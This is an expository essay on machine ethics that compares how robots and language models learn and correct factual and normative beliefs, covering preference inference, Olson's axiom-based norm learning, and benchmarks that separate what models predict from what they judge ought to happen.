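and then C′(s) × CW′(a, s) = C(s) × CW(a, s) in every situation. Every option keeps its total, so every choice stays the same, in the garden or anywhere else. An observer who wants to lower a robot's credence that the patient is clear-headed from 0.8 to 0.4 can do it by counting everything that might happen to her double if she is clear-headed and a third as much if she is confused.

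These would be strange values, and we normally rule them out by assuming that some things, such as money, are worth the same whichever way an uncertain question turns out. With that assumption, a bet on whether the patient is clear-headed reveals a robot's credence. The decisions and bets that Smolin and Wilder gave language models rely on it too, because they can reveal a degree of belief only if the models take the stated stakes at face value. The assumption is usually reasonable, but the choices themselves don't show that it is true.

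### A preference for every behaviour

So far the observer has been able to assume that a robot does whatever its beliefs and values favour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, since people don't behave like that. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers a reward function, a score for each act in each situation. They describe the agent as a pair. The reward function R holds what it wants, and a planner p turns this into a policy π, which fixes what it does in every situation:

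p(R) = π

The planner includes everything that turns what an agent wants into what it does, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The robot with the bad microphone has a fault in its planner, and the robot with the weak rule has a fault in its reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann then assume an observer that knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, and so can already predict everything the agent will do. Every reward function R is still compatible with that policy, because there is a planner that ignores R and always outputs π. An agent that never gives drugs to unwilling patients could therefore value their refusals, value nothing, or want above all to force pills on people.

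The usual way to deal with too many hypotheses is to prefer the simplest, and one would expect a planner that ignores what the agent wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Three silly explanations do very well:

- The agent wants nothing and is built to follow π.
- The agent wants, in each situation, to do exactly what π prescribes, and does what it wants.
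- The agent wants to avoid exactly what π prescribes, and always does what it least wants.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the policy π. Every explanation that fits must contain at least that much information, because π can be worked out from it. An account of a person's real goals and real biases is longer.

Even if we ruled out the silly explanations, behaviour wouldn't be enough to reveal what an agent wants. Reversing both halves of the true pair (p, R) gives an agent that wants the opposite of what the real one wants and plans so as to get the opposite of what it wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. They add only about two minus signs to a program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a nurse who tries to help her patients and mostly succeeds from one who tries to harm them and mostly fails.

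Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in this result. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They argue only that this won't happen in a reasonable language, and "reasonable" has no settled definition.

They present their result as an instance of the is–ought gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is loose. The gap they describe lies between two kinds of facts, since it is as much a fact that a nurse cares about refusals as that a ward has a rule. It resembles Hume's gap in that the observer can't cross it without a further premise.

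Researchers had already found two milder forms of the problem. The first is harmless, because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change what it should do. In the second, two reward functions make the same acts optimal in one environment but different acts optimal in another. An observer can resolve this by choosing further environments and seeing what the agent does there, provided that it acts optimally. If it makes mistakes of an unknown kind, more environments may not help, because its planning can be wrong in all of them.

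An observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes at random but make serious ones less often. This fits some data but misleads the observer when mistakes are systematic. If a robot's microphone fails every time a patient whispers, an observer who expects random errors will conclude that the robot dislikes quiet patients. Other researchers build in particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer these along with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann think the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply. They are optimistic about finding some, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational and so must already share such assumptions.

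The hospital could also query the robot by asking whether it believed the patient was confused. The answer is one more piece of behaviour, and it helps show which belief was wrong only if the observer assumes that the robot reports what it actually believes.

### Finding the fault and mending it

A hospital that owns the robot can inspect its internals, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. If the builders stored facts and norms separately, as the input/output systems do, a technician can see whether the error is in a fact (0.4 instead of 0.8) or a norm (5 instead of 10). Correcting the fact takes a better microphone or better data, while correcting the norm takes a different rule.

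It matters which fault the technician fixes. Suppose she can't see inside the robot with the bad microphone and decides to make it more careful, raising the badness of overriding a refusal from 10 to 20. In front of the same patient, the expected badness of overriding is now 0.4 × 20 = 8, which exceeds the benefit of 5, so the robot leaves the tray and she reports it as repaired. The next patient is confused. The robot hears him well and gives credence 0.3 to his being clear-headed. A sound robot would calculate an expected badness of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and give the drug, but this one calculates 0.3 × 20 = 6, and he misses his dose. Giving the robot with the weak rule a perfect microphone would not help. Even if it became certain that a patient was clear-headed, the expected badness would be only 1 × 5 = 5, which is no more than the benefit.

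Machine ethics was slow to address factual beliefs. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs criticises earlier proposals, whether based on deontic logic or neural networks, for assuming that the robot already had the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier was surrendering. To isolate the problem, he imagines a robot with one rule, that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. But when it is ordered to turn towards the tower and go straight, it drives through it, because it hasn't been told that driving into the cans would knock them down.

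Briggs's designers give the robot that knowledge, so the operator tells it that its sensor is broken and the tower is really green. They make it trust its own sensors, so the operator says that the owner has just given him the red tower. Finally they make it disbelieve everything an operator says after giving an unethical order. This stops anyone from tricking it, but it also means that users who forgot which tower was whose can't explain their mistake. The rule stays the same throughout and is never at fault. Briggs concludes that an ethical robot also needs to foresee the effects of its acts and work out what the people around it believe and intend.

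Briggs also describes a simpler method from the roboticist Ron Arkin. When Arkin's robot learns that it has acted unethically, it adds to a counter that represents guilt, and the higher the counter, the more cautiously it acts. Briggs regards this as a less demanding alternative to finding out what went wrong. It may be sensible when there's no time for a diagnosis, but the technician did the same thing when she raised 10 to 20, and the confused patient would miss his dose in the same way.

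Separate storage makes diagnosis easy only if the builders put each entry in the right place, and some entries don't clearly belong in either store. "The patient is confused" looks like a fact but depends on a judgment about what staff may do to people, because somebody had to decide how confused a patient must be before her refusal stops counting. If the builders set this threshold too low, the robot will override refusals that it ought to respect, and a technician will find the error in the table of facts. She may well order a better test for confusion, which will measure confusion more accurately but leave the threshold too low.

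## How can a machine learn each kind of belief and correct its mistakes?

Nurses can teach a robot how confused a patient must be before her refusal stops counting, and later teach it a better or worse threshold. If the robot's builders write the threshold into its program instead, only they can change it. Olson's dissertation tries to combine the two methods. His system learns from people what they think ought to be done, and checks what it learns against a few norms that people cannot teach it to abandon.

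### Learning what one person accepts

A machine can learn normative beliefs from normative testimony, in which people tell it what ought, ought not or may be done. But people change their minds and rarely list their exceptions in advance. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) imagine that Karli tells an assistant program not to share her medical records. After marrying, she says it may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. The program treats this later, narrower permission as an exception to the ban.

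Suppose instead that Karli first tells the program to share her health conditions with her children, and later forbids it to share her medical records. The ban covers everything in the earlier instruction and so cancels it. But if Karli forbids the program to tell her husband about her prescriptions, a general permission to share her records doesn't lift that narrower ban, even if she gives it later.

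These rules only estimate what Karli accepts. She may be happy for her children to know about her health and may not have had them in mind when she announced the ban. If so, she can correct the program by saying so. The program also uses her norms only to block its own plans. If she says that it must tell her children something, it doesn't do so on its own, but it no longer refuses when another plan calls for telling them.

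### Learning what a group accepts

Learning the norms of a group is harder because its members disagree and don't always say what they think. Olson imagines a visitor who wants to know what an invented people, the Flarps, think about wearing shoes in public. A Flarp named Karli tells her in the library that people don't have to wear shoes. Another Flarp, Demarcus, yells at a customer to put on shoes in the coffee shop where he works, just after his boss has scolded him. Karli's remark leaves open whether shoes are optional or forbidden, and Demarcus may not mean what he says.

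Olson represents this evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory. Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among the possible answers, here "obligatory", "optional" and "impermissible". Dempster–Shafer theory also lets the visitor assign part of the total to a set of answers without dividing it among them. The part she assigns to the set of all three represents ignorance. Olson calls the result a deontic belief function.

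The visitor thinks people speak freely in the library, so she gives Karli a reliability of 0.9. She gives Demarcus 0.3 because his boss was listening. She therefore assigns 0.9 to {optional, impermissible} based on Karli's answer, and the remaining 0.1 to the set of all three answers. She assigns 0.3 to {obligatory} based on Demarcus's answer, and the remaining 0.7 to the set of all three. Karli's 0.1 doesn't support "obligatory", because if Karli was insincere, the visitor has learned nothing from her.

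To combine the two speakers' numbers, the visitor multiplies each of Karli's by each of Demarcus's and assigns each product to the answers that both allow.

| | Karli: optional or impermissible (0.9) | Karli: no information (0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | contradiction, 0.27 | obligatory, 0.03 |
| Demarcus: no information (0.7) | optional or impermissible, 0.63 | no information, 0.07 |

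The contradictory 0.27 represents the case in which both speakers are reliable, which can't be so if they disagree. The visitor discards it and divides the other three numbers by the 0.73 that is left:

- optional or impermissible: 0.63 / 0.73 ≈ 0.863
- obligatory: 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 0.041
- no information: 0.07 / 0.73 ≈ 0.096

The evidence directly supports "the Flarps think shoes are not required" to degree 0.863. Adding the 0.096 of evidence that is compatible with this conclusion but doesn't directly support it gives an upper limit of 0.959. Olson's learner accepts a conclusion when the midpoint of these two limits is at least 0.9. Here the midpoint is about 0.911, so the visitor accepts that the Flarps don't require shoes.

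Olson and Forbus's *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* describes a visitor who still has no view, at the end of the day, on whether an action is optional or impermissible. Each has direct support of 0 and an upper limit of 0.959. Ordinary probability would have made her split the 0.9 from Karli's testimony between the two, with no evidence for any particular split.

The reliabilities come from what Olson calls the "as reliable as me" hypothesis. The visitor asks herself how often she would speak her mind in a library, or with her boss standing over her, and assumes that other people are like her. A robot has no such experience to draw on, which Olson acknowledges and leaves as an open problem. In his experiment, he set every speaker's reliability to 0.9.

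Repetition also has too much influence. Olson's rule ignores a remark that the visitor has already counted, but treats a new remark by the same speaker as new evidence. If Demarcus yells a second time, again with reliability 0.3, the midpoint for "not required" falls to 0.86 and the visitor no longer accepts it. After his thirteenth shout, she accepts that the Flarps think shoes are obligatory. Olson recognises that one person could flood the system with testimony and suggests counting only each speaker's latest remark.

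What people accept can also differ from what they do. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes an earlier system that kept separate evidence for how people judge a behaviour and for how common it is. With both, a machine could learn that people often eat on the bus but think it wrong.

### The argument from luck

To be guided by a norm, a machine has to adopt it as its own. The simplest policy is to adopt whatever the people around it accept. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and Microsoft took it down within a day because it was posting racist and misogynistic messages. Olson points out that his own learner has the same weakness. If the Flarps thought murder was fine, a machine that adopted their norms would think so too.

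He argues that such a machine wouldn't know that murder is wrong even if its teachers were good. He starts from an example by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Gullible Joe believes whatever people tell him. As a joke, his friends tell him that the moon is made of cheese, and it turns out that it is. Joe's belief is true only by luck, because he would have believed his friends even if the moon had been rock. A scientist who tested a sample would have reached a different conclusion if the moon had been different, so she knows what it is made of.

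Olson's proof applies this idea to norms.

1. Some norms are true whatever anyone thinks. Suppose "harming people is impermissible" is one.
2. A machine learns this norm purely from the verdicts that its teachers attach to behaviour. Its belief is true.
3. The teachers could easily have given the opposite verdicts. They might have come from an internet forum for malicious people, or been joking, or been tired. No law of nature would have to be different.
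4. Those teachers would have led the machine to believe that harming people is permissible, and this would still be false.
5. So the machine's actual belief is true only by luck, and it doesn't know that harming people is impermissible.

The proof doesn't depend on which norm we choose, so if it is valid, it applies to every norm that a machine learns in this way.

Step 1 assumes moral realism. Olson takes it for granted and says that without it he isn't sure ethics has much to offer. An expressivist can reject realism and still keep most of the practical conclusion. Someone who opposes harming people also opposes it in the case where trolls trained the machine, and so has a reason not to build a machine that would follow them. For the expressivist, only the claim about knowledge is in doubt. A relativist, who thinks that right and wrong are whatever a society accepts, would reject more,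 because on that view a machine that learned the norms of a cruel society would have learned the right norms for living there.

Step 3 also depends on how easily the teachers could all have been wrong. Suppose a machine follows the majority of eleven teachers, each of whom independently gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. The majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000, which makes it more reliable than many instruments. The proof is much stronger when teachers make the same mistakes, as Tay's did, or as whole societies did when they approved of slavery.

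Beliefs about facts are open to the same luck if a machine learns them only from people. Olson argues that a machine with sensors can check facts for itself. The ward robot can open the cupboard and count the boxes of gauze, but it can't observe that nobody ought to force pills on a patient. Since facts alone never entail a norm, it can support a norm only with a more basic norm, then support that with another, until it reaches norms that it accepts without further support. Olson calls these moral axioms, and thinks they do for norms what the senses do for facts.

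### Deriving norms from axioms

The norm-grounding problem is the task of deriving a particular norm N from a set of moral axioms M and background knowledge B about the world, written M ∪ B ⊢ N. In Olson's example, the axiom is that harming is impermissible in any context:

Imp(harming, ⊤)

driving drunk ⇒ harming

so Imp(driving drunk, ⊤)

A machine that can derive a norm in this way adopts it, whatever other people say. If it can't derive a norm for some behaviour, it adopts the one that the people around it accept. It would therefore take off its shoes among people who forbid wearing them, but refuse to drive drunk even among people who recommend it.

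Because the derivation uses facts, correcting a factual belief can correct a norm. In a video game where a car crash hurts nobody, the second line is false and the prohibition no longer follows. Suppose the ward robot wrongly believes that grapefruit juice is harmless with a patient's medicine, when the juice makes the drug build up in her blood. The robot will see nothing wrong with bringing her a glass. Once a pharmacist corrects that belief, the robot can derive a norm about juice from the axiom against harm, so the pharmacist doesn't have to add one.

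### The inverted world

Developmental psychologists test whether someone's norms depend on what other people say. They ask whether it is all right for a child to hit his brother, and then whether it would be all right if an authority allowed it. Most people say no both times. But for a breach of convention, such as a boy going into the girls' bathroom, they change their answer once the authority allows it. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) proposes giving machines the same test, with bad teaching in place of the authority's permission.

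In his dissertation, Olson carried this out with 133 descriptions of transgressions from psychological studies, of which 109 were distinct (34 moral and 75 conventional). He turned each into testimony. Speakers gave the usual verdicts in the "normal world" and the opposite ones in the "inverted world", where people ought to hit each other, talk back to their teachers and eat with their fingers.

Olson taught both sets of verdicts to a version of his system with moral axioms and to a version without them. Six of the seven axioms prohibit restricting someone's freedom, treating people unfairly, keeping them from resources they need, harming them, lying, and breaking agreements. The seventh requires helping others. The system drew on a large existing database of general knowledge, to which he added 120 facts and 20 rules, such as a rule that banishing someone for being disabled is discriminatory.

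| Teaching | Axioms | Moral cases judged correctly (of 34) | Conventions learned as taught (of 75) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal world | no | 34 | 75 |
| Normal world | yes | 34 | 75 |
| Inverted world | no | 0 | 75 |
| Inverted world | yes | 28 | 74 |

The results in three of the four rows were almost inevitable. A single statement with reliability 0.9 has a midpoint of 0.95, which is above the threshold, so the system accepts anything it hears once if nobody disagrees. Olson then tested it on the cases it had just heard about. Only the last row is informative. With axioms, the system rejected most of the immoral teaching and still adopted 74 of the 75 unusual conventions. The only convention it resisted was the verdict about talking back to a teacher, because its general knowledge linked that act to harm.

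The system got all 27 cases that fell under a prohibition right, but only one of the seven that fell under the duty to help. The six moral failures result from the principle of inheritance, which also produced the odd duty to post a letter or burn it. Under this principle, a prohibition carries over to more specific acts, while a duty carries over only to more general ones. Hitting someone is a way of harming him, so if harming is impermissible, hitting is too. Helping an injured person is a way of helping someone, but one can help someone without helping the injured person, so the general duty to help doesn't imply a duty to help that person.

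A ward robot built like this would refuse to hit a patient, whatever it had heard. But bad teachers could persuade it to leave a patient on the floor after a fall. Olson suggests writing more specific duties, such as helping anyone who is unconscious. The system could also be made to work out that leaving the patient there would cause harm, so that a prohibition applies.

The score of 28 out of 34 may also overstate the system's ability. Where the psychological studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson labelled it to agree with his axioms. He put the questions to the system in logical notation, so it didn't have to interpret English descriptions. The system can apply an axiom to an act only if its database links the two. Olson says he hasn't tried it on complicated real cases, where many of those links would be missing.

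### Who corrects the axioms?

Olson's proof seems to apply to his own seven axioms, because their designers, like the teachers in step 3, could have been malicious or tired and chosen others. Olson raised this objection in 2022, comparing the designers to a God whose commands are right because he issues them. He answers that the axioms are few and abstract, and so depend less on the outlook of one society. In the dissertation he adds that designers should choose them behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know what position they would have in society. He concedes that this may not defeat the objection.

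Olson's answer treats the designers as more reliable than Twitter users, but a machine could get the same benefit from better teachers. A short list is easier to check, since a hospital's ethics committee can read and dispute seven sentences but not ten million labelled examples. Reading the list helps less with finding omissions. If Olson had left out the axiom against lying, his system would have learned in the inverted world that people ought to lie, and nothing in it would have flagged the error unless a lie also broke another axiom. Abstract wording can also hide a choice. The axiom against harm protects "agents", for example, so somebody has to decide who counts as an agent.

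The other half of the argument is that machines can check their factual beliefs by perception. Perception is fallible, as the example of the robot with the bad microphone showed, and Olson claims only that it is safe under normal conditions. A harder problem appears in one of his footnotes. A camera supplies coloured dots, and software has to turn them into the belief that the patient is asleep. Engineers often train such software on pictures that people have labelled. If those people had swapped "asleep" and "awake", the robot would see sleeping patients as awake, and Olson's proof would apply to its perception.

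Even so, the robot could discover the mistake, because patients it took to be awake wouldn't reply when it spoke to them, and their breathing would be slow and regular. Factual beliefs are easier to correct because there are usually several ways to check them, and these methods fail for different reasons. But this doesn't hold for every fact. Whether Demarcus means what he yells is a factual question, but Olson himself says that we can't perceive minds as we perceive dice rolls.

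Moral naturalists hold that moral facts are facts about the natural world, and so that observation can be evidence about norms. If an act is wrong because of the suffering it causes, then seeing a patient struggle while staff hold her down is evidence that they are acting wrongly. Olson could reply that the observer sees her suffering but not that suffering makes acts wrong. The naturalist can answer that nobody sees that heat is the motion of molecules either, and we accept it because it explains so much of what we do see. The question is then whether any moral theory can be accepted on the same grounds, and philosophers have not agreed on one that can.

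Defenders of reflective equilibrium, another of Rawls's ideas, think that norms have a different kind of evidence. They compare general principles with considered judgments about particular cases, and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit. For example, Olson's axiom implies that surgeons ought not to operate, because cutting someone open harms her, but almost everyone judges that they may. In reflective equilibrium, that judgment would count against the axiom, and we might amend it to exempt harm that a patient accepts for the sake of her health.

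Olson's system can't do this, because norms it derives from axioms always override norms it learned from people. He lists the surgeon among his unsolved problems, along with possible bias in the axioms and the system's inability to produce or criticise them. He suggests the system might offer reasons for and against an act and leave the verdict to a person.

Letting people's judgments revise the axioms would bring back the problem the axioms were meant to solve. In the inverted world, every judgment the system hears about hitting counts against the axiom on harm. A defender of reflective equilibrium would reply that only considered judgments count, those made calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. But then the machine has to tell whose judgments meet this standard. Karli's reliability of 0.9 measures how likely she is to say what she thinks. To revise an axiom on her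 word, the machine would also need to know how good her moral judgment is.

### Principles that set a test

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, also want machines to combine built-in principles with learning, but they give learning a smaller role. They think a machine should learn facts, including facts about what people value, but should never adopt a norm just because people hold it. They consider adding the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what, which would make the step from people's values to a norm valid, but we could still ask what justifies that premise. They also argue that training machines on the opinions of professional ethicists wouldn't solve the problem, because studies have found that ethicists' judgments are biased too.

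On their approach, an ethical principle yields a test for each action plan, and observation settles whether the plan passes. An action plan consists of an act and the agent's reasons for it. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. The generalisation principle requires that he could rationally believe it possible for everyone with those reasons to do the same while the reasons still held for him. If C stands for the reasons, A for the act and a for the agent, the test is

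◇<sub>a</sub>P(∀x(C(x) ⇒<sub>x</sub> A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇<sub>a</sub> means "a can rationally believe that", and C(x) ⇒<sub>x</sub> A(x) means that x treats the reasons as justifying the act. The theft fails the test because if everyone who wanted a watch and could get away with stealing it did so, shops would install security and the thief could no longer get away with it. Kim and colleagues suggest checking this prediction by asking shop owners what they would do. Similarly, an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner fails the test if other drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance driver did this.

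People's values matter in this scheme because they affect the consequences of an act. In some places drivers pull out into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and others expect this and make room. Elsewhere the same move would cause accidents. Kim and colleagues assess the move with a second principle, that an agent should choose the act with the greatest expected benefit for everyone affected, as long as it also satisfies the other principles. A self-driving car might therefore wait for a gap in one country and not in another. Olson's system could end up driving the same way, but it would do so by adopting each country's norm, unless the norm conflicted with an axiom, whereas Kim and colleagues' car would treat the custom as evidence about the risk of accidents.

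Kim and colleagues also have a different answer to the charge that designers could have chosen other principles. They derive theirs from what they call the universality of reason, which holds that anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an act must accept that the same reasons would justify it for anybody else. On this view, designers who rejected the generalisation principle would be inconsistent, rather than just making a different choice. Kim and colleagues leave the full defence of this claim to other work, and many philosophers doubt that consistency alone can rule out theft. If it can't, their principles need support from elsewhere, as Olson's axioms do.

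The verdict also depends on how one describes the plan. A thief might say he stole a watch because he wanted it, the guard was at lunch and the shop was empty. So few people would have all these reasons that shops might not react, and the theft could pass the test. Kim and colleagues reply that a plan should contain only the most general conditions that the agent takes as justifying the act. This is easier to check in a machine whose rules are written down than in a thief, and Kim and colleagues accept that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions would have to consist of such rules.

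The wording of plans matters most for their third principle, respect for autonomy, which forbids interfering with another person's ethical plans without her informed consent. In their example, a man starts to cross the road to catch a bus and doesn't notice an oncoming car. Someone who pulls him back doesn't violate his autonomy, because his plan was to cross only if no cars were coming.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because she mistakes it for the blood thinner that once made her bleed. If she planned to refuse the blood thinner, forcing the antibiotic on her doesn't conflict with her plan, and the robot passes the autonomy test. The robot fails if she planned to refuse any pill that nobody had explained to her. It can ask her which plan she had and tell her what the pill is.

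## Do language models answer "what is" and "what ought to be" differently?

Olson's system and Kim and colleagues' car store their norms as written rules, which a technician can read and tell apart from facts. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, has no such list of rules. The easiest way to test whether it distinguishes facts from norms is to ask it what is likely to happen and what ought to happen in the same case, and compare the answers.

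The answers to "what is" and "what ought to be" should differ wherever people don't do what they ought to. Suppose the staff on a ward ought to wash their hands before touching a patient, and do so about half the time. A robot deciding whether to disinfect a bed rail needs to know what the staff do, while a robot training a new nurse needs to know the rule. If the first robot assumes the staff follow the rule, it will leave germs on the rail.

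### Two candidates, two questions

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind, the Normative–Descriptive Calibration Benchmark. Its 697 scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each describes two people with identical qualifications who differ only in race, gender, age or social class. In one scenario, a pharmacy chain is choosing between two pharmacists with the same degree and experience, a white woman aged 18 to 30 and a Black woman aged 30 to 60. Candidate A always belongs to the group historically treated better, and candidate B to one that has faced documented discrimination.

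Six models answered two prompts about every scenario. The descriptive prompt asks what is most likely to happen in the real world, for example who will get the interview. The normative prompt tells the model that it is the final decision-maker and asks what should happen. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled each answer as favouring A, favouring B or treating them equally. Declining to choose counted as equal treatment. One of the paper's authors labelled 720 answers without seeing the model's labels and agreed with 98.8% of them.

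Bhargava and colleagues calculate three scores from these labels. The normative engagement rate (NER) is the share of normative prompts that get an equal answer. The normative leakage rate (NLR) is the share of descriptive prompts that get one, and the name reflects the idea that a norm of equality has leaked into a prediction. The normative–descriptive separation (NDS) is the difference:

NDS = NER − NLR

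A model that always predicts unequal treatment and always decides on equal treatment scores +1. In criminal justice, Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.95 (1.00 − 0.05) because it gave the two defendants the same sentence under every normative prompt but predicted the same sentence in only 5% of cases. GPT-5.5 scored 0 there because it gave equal answers to every prompt of both kinds. The table shows each model's average score over the six domains, first as Bhargava and colleagues ran the test and then with one sentence removed from the normative prompt.

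| Model | NDS | NDS without "You must select one candidate" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

### When the model has to choose

The sentence "You must select one candidate" appears in 255 normative prompts, mostly about hiring and housing, where only one interview slot or flat is available. It appears in none of the descriptive prompts. A model that rates neither candidate's claim as stronger can therefore get credit for equal treatment only by ignoring that instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to choose in 22% of these scenarios with the sentence and in 94% without it.

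The sentence also explains GPT-5.5's negative score. In hiring, GPT-5.5 predicted equal treatment in all 150 scenarios but picked a candidate in 66 of them when told to pick somebody, which gives an NDS of −0.44. Without the sentence, it treated the candidates equally in every hiring and housing scenario. GPT-5.5 gives the same answer to both questions unless a prompt forces it to choose, so the negative score doesn't show that it discriminates more when it decides than when it predicts.

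The models' forced choices depended heavily on the order of the candidates. In the main test, candidate A always came first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose A about 84% of the time when deciding between two job applicants. When Bhargava and colleagues reversed the order, it chose A only about 5% of the time. All six models favoured whichever applicant came first, and once the order was averaged out, all six leaned slightly or clearly towards the marginalised applicant in hiring. Reversing the order moved the average NDS by at most 0.15 and left the models' ranking unchanged. But a model that picks an applicant for being listed first has no view about who deserves the job, even though its answer to "who should be picked?" reads like one.

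### What the separation score measures

Bhargava and colleagues describe NDS as a measure of behaviour and make no claim about a model's internal reasoning. A one-line program with no beliefs about discrimination or fairness could score +1 by answering "equal" whenever the prompt contains "final decision-maker" and "candidate A" otherwise.

Their wording tests show how much depends on such cues. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing the word "should" made almost no difference, because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision-maker. Removing "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's average from +0.51 to +0.06, although the question still began "In the real world". Without "likely", the model may have read the question as asking what each person ought to get. A model that needs a clear signal can still have both kinds of belief, but the score alone isn't enough to distinguish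 it from one that has only learned which style of answer goes with which phrase.

Low scores are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 predicted equal treatment in at least 89% of scenarios in every domain. It may wrongly believe that employers and landlords ignore race. It may know about discrimination but avoid predicting that the white applicant will be chosen, because its training rewarded answers that sound fair. Or it may think, reasonably, that nobody can predict who will be chosen in a single case. NDS counts all of these as leakage, as Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge for the cautious answers. Asking for a probability might help. A cautious forecaster who knows the research on discrimination would give the white applicant a slightly higher chance, while one who thinks employers ignore race would give both applicants the same chance.

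A model can also leave out points it is able to make, depending on how a question is asked. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should make. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 68 to 72% of those points in ordinary answers and 84 to 89% when they wrote lists of their own. Much smaller models also covered 81 to 86% with lists, so a long list may earn credit without much skill at weighing the points. Even so, a model may have learned points that its ordinary answer leaves out.

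### Is equal treatment the right answer?

The benchmark treats equality as the correct normative answer when qualifications are identical. Bhargava and colleagues take this standard from American anti-discrimination law and from audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ in only one trait, such as the applicant's race. They accept that the standard is contested. Supporters of affirmative action may think the marginalised candidate ought to be chosen in a tie, as may followers of John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off.

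They argue that NDS is meaningful on either view because it ignores which candidate a model favours. But for the same reason, it measures separation well only for models that accept equal treatment as the norm. If a model predicts that the white applicant will get the job and says that the Black applicant should, it has separated the two questions as sharply as possible, but neither answer is equal, so the scenario adds nothing to its NDS. In the paper's opening example, Claude Opus 4.6 similarly predicts that one applicant for a technician's job will be picked and then picks the other. Opus 4.6 favoured opposite candidates under the two prompts in 64 of the 150 hiring scenarios, though the listing order also affects these choices. A model that consistently predicted discrimination and consistently favoured its victims would score 0, the same as a model that didn't distinguish the two questions.

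### Predicting what people do

Bhargava and colleagues can't check whether a model's predictions are true, because the candidates are invented. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared models' predictions with 10,050 decisions by real people. Developers usually train a language model first to continue text, which produces a base model, and then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly, which produces what Shapira and colleagues call an aligned model. If this adjustment teaches a model what people approve of, it might make the model worse at predicting what people actually do.

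Shapira and colleagues collected 120 pairs of base and aligned models, each pair from the same developer, and compared the models' predictions with decisions people had made in games of several rounds. In some games, players bargained over a sum of money that lost value each round, haggled over a price, or decided whether to believe a seller who might be lying about quality. In others, they repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with another player. Each model received the rules and everything that had happened so far. The researchers read off the probability the model gave to each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject", instead of having it write an answer. They then calculated how well these probabilities correlated with what the players did.

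The base model predicted human decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, but the size of its advantage varied by game. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the base model's correlation with human decisions was typically higher by 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in price negotiation, which are large gaps given that the maximum correlation is 1. In the repeated games of cooperation and coordination, it was higher by only 0.11.

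Shapira and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for what the second stage of training does in theory:

π\*(x) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here π<sub>0</sub>(x) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer x, r(x) is how highly raters value it, and β sets how far training can move the model. Suppose the base model gives a 30% chance that a player will accept a stingy offer, and raters value the agreeable answer, "accept", 2β more than "reject". Training multiplies the odds of "accept" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 76%. If players accept such offers 30% of the time, the aligned model's estimate will be far too high.

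The aligned models predicted better in simpler settings, so the second stage doesn't seem to simply damage the model. They beat the base models in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even within bargaining, they won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on, when players had begun to react to how the other side had treated them. The base models kept their advantage in bargaining and price negotiation, winning 105 of 108 comparisons, even when the models were asked the factual question explicitly by being told to predict what a human would do.

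In this study, "normative" covers both the behaviour that raters approve of, such as being fair and cooperative, and the behaviour that game theory recommends to a self-interested player. These can conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Game theory recommends betrayal in a single round, while raters would presumably prefer cooperation. Shapira and colleagues found that aligned models' predictions were closer than base models' to game theory's answers in single-round games. Their evidence that aligned models expect people to be nicer than people really are is less direct, because they inferred it from where the predictions failed. Neither tendency is itself a belief about how players ought to act.

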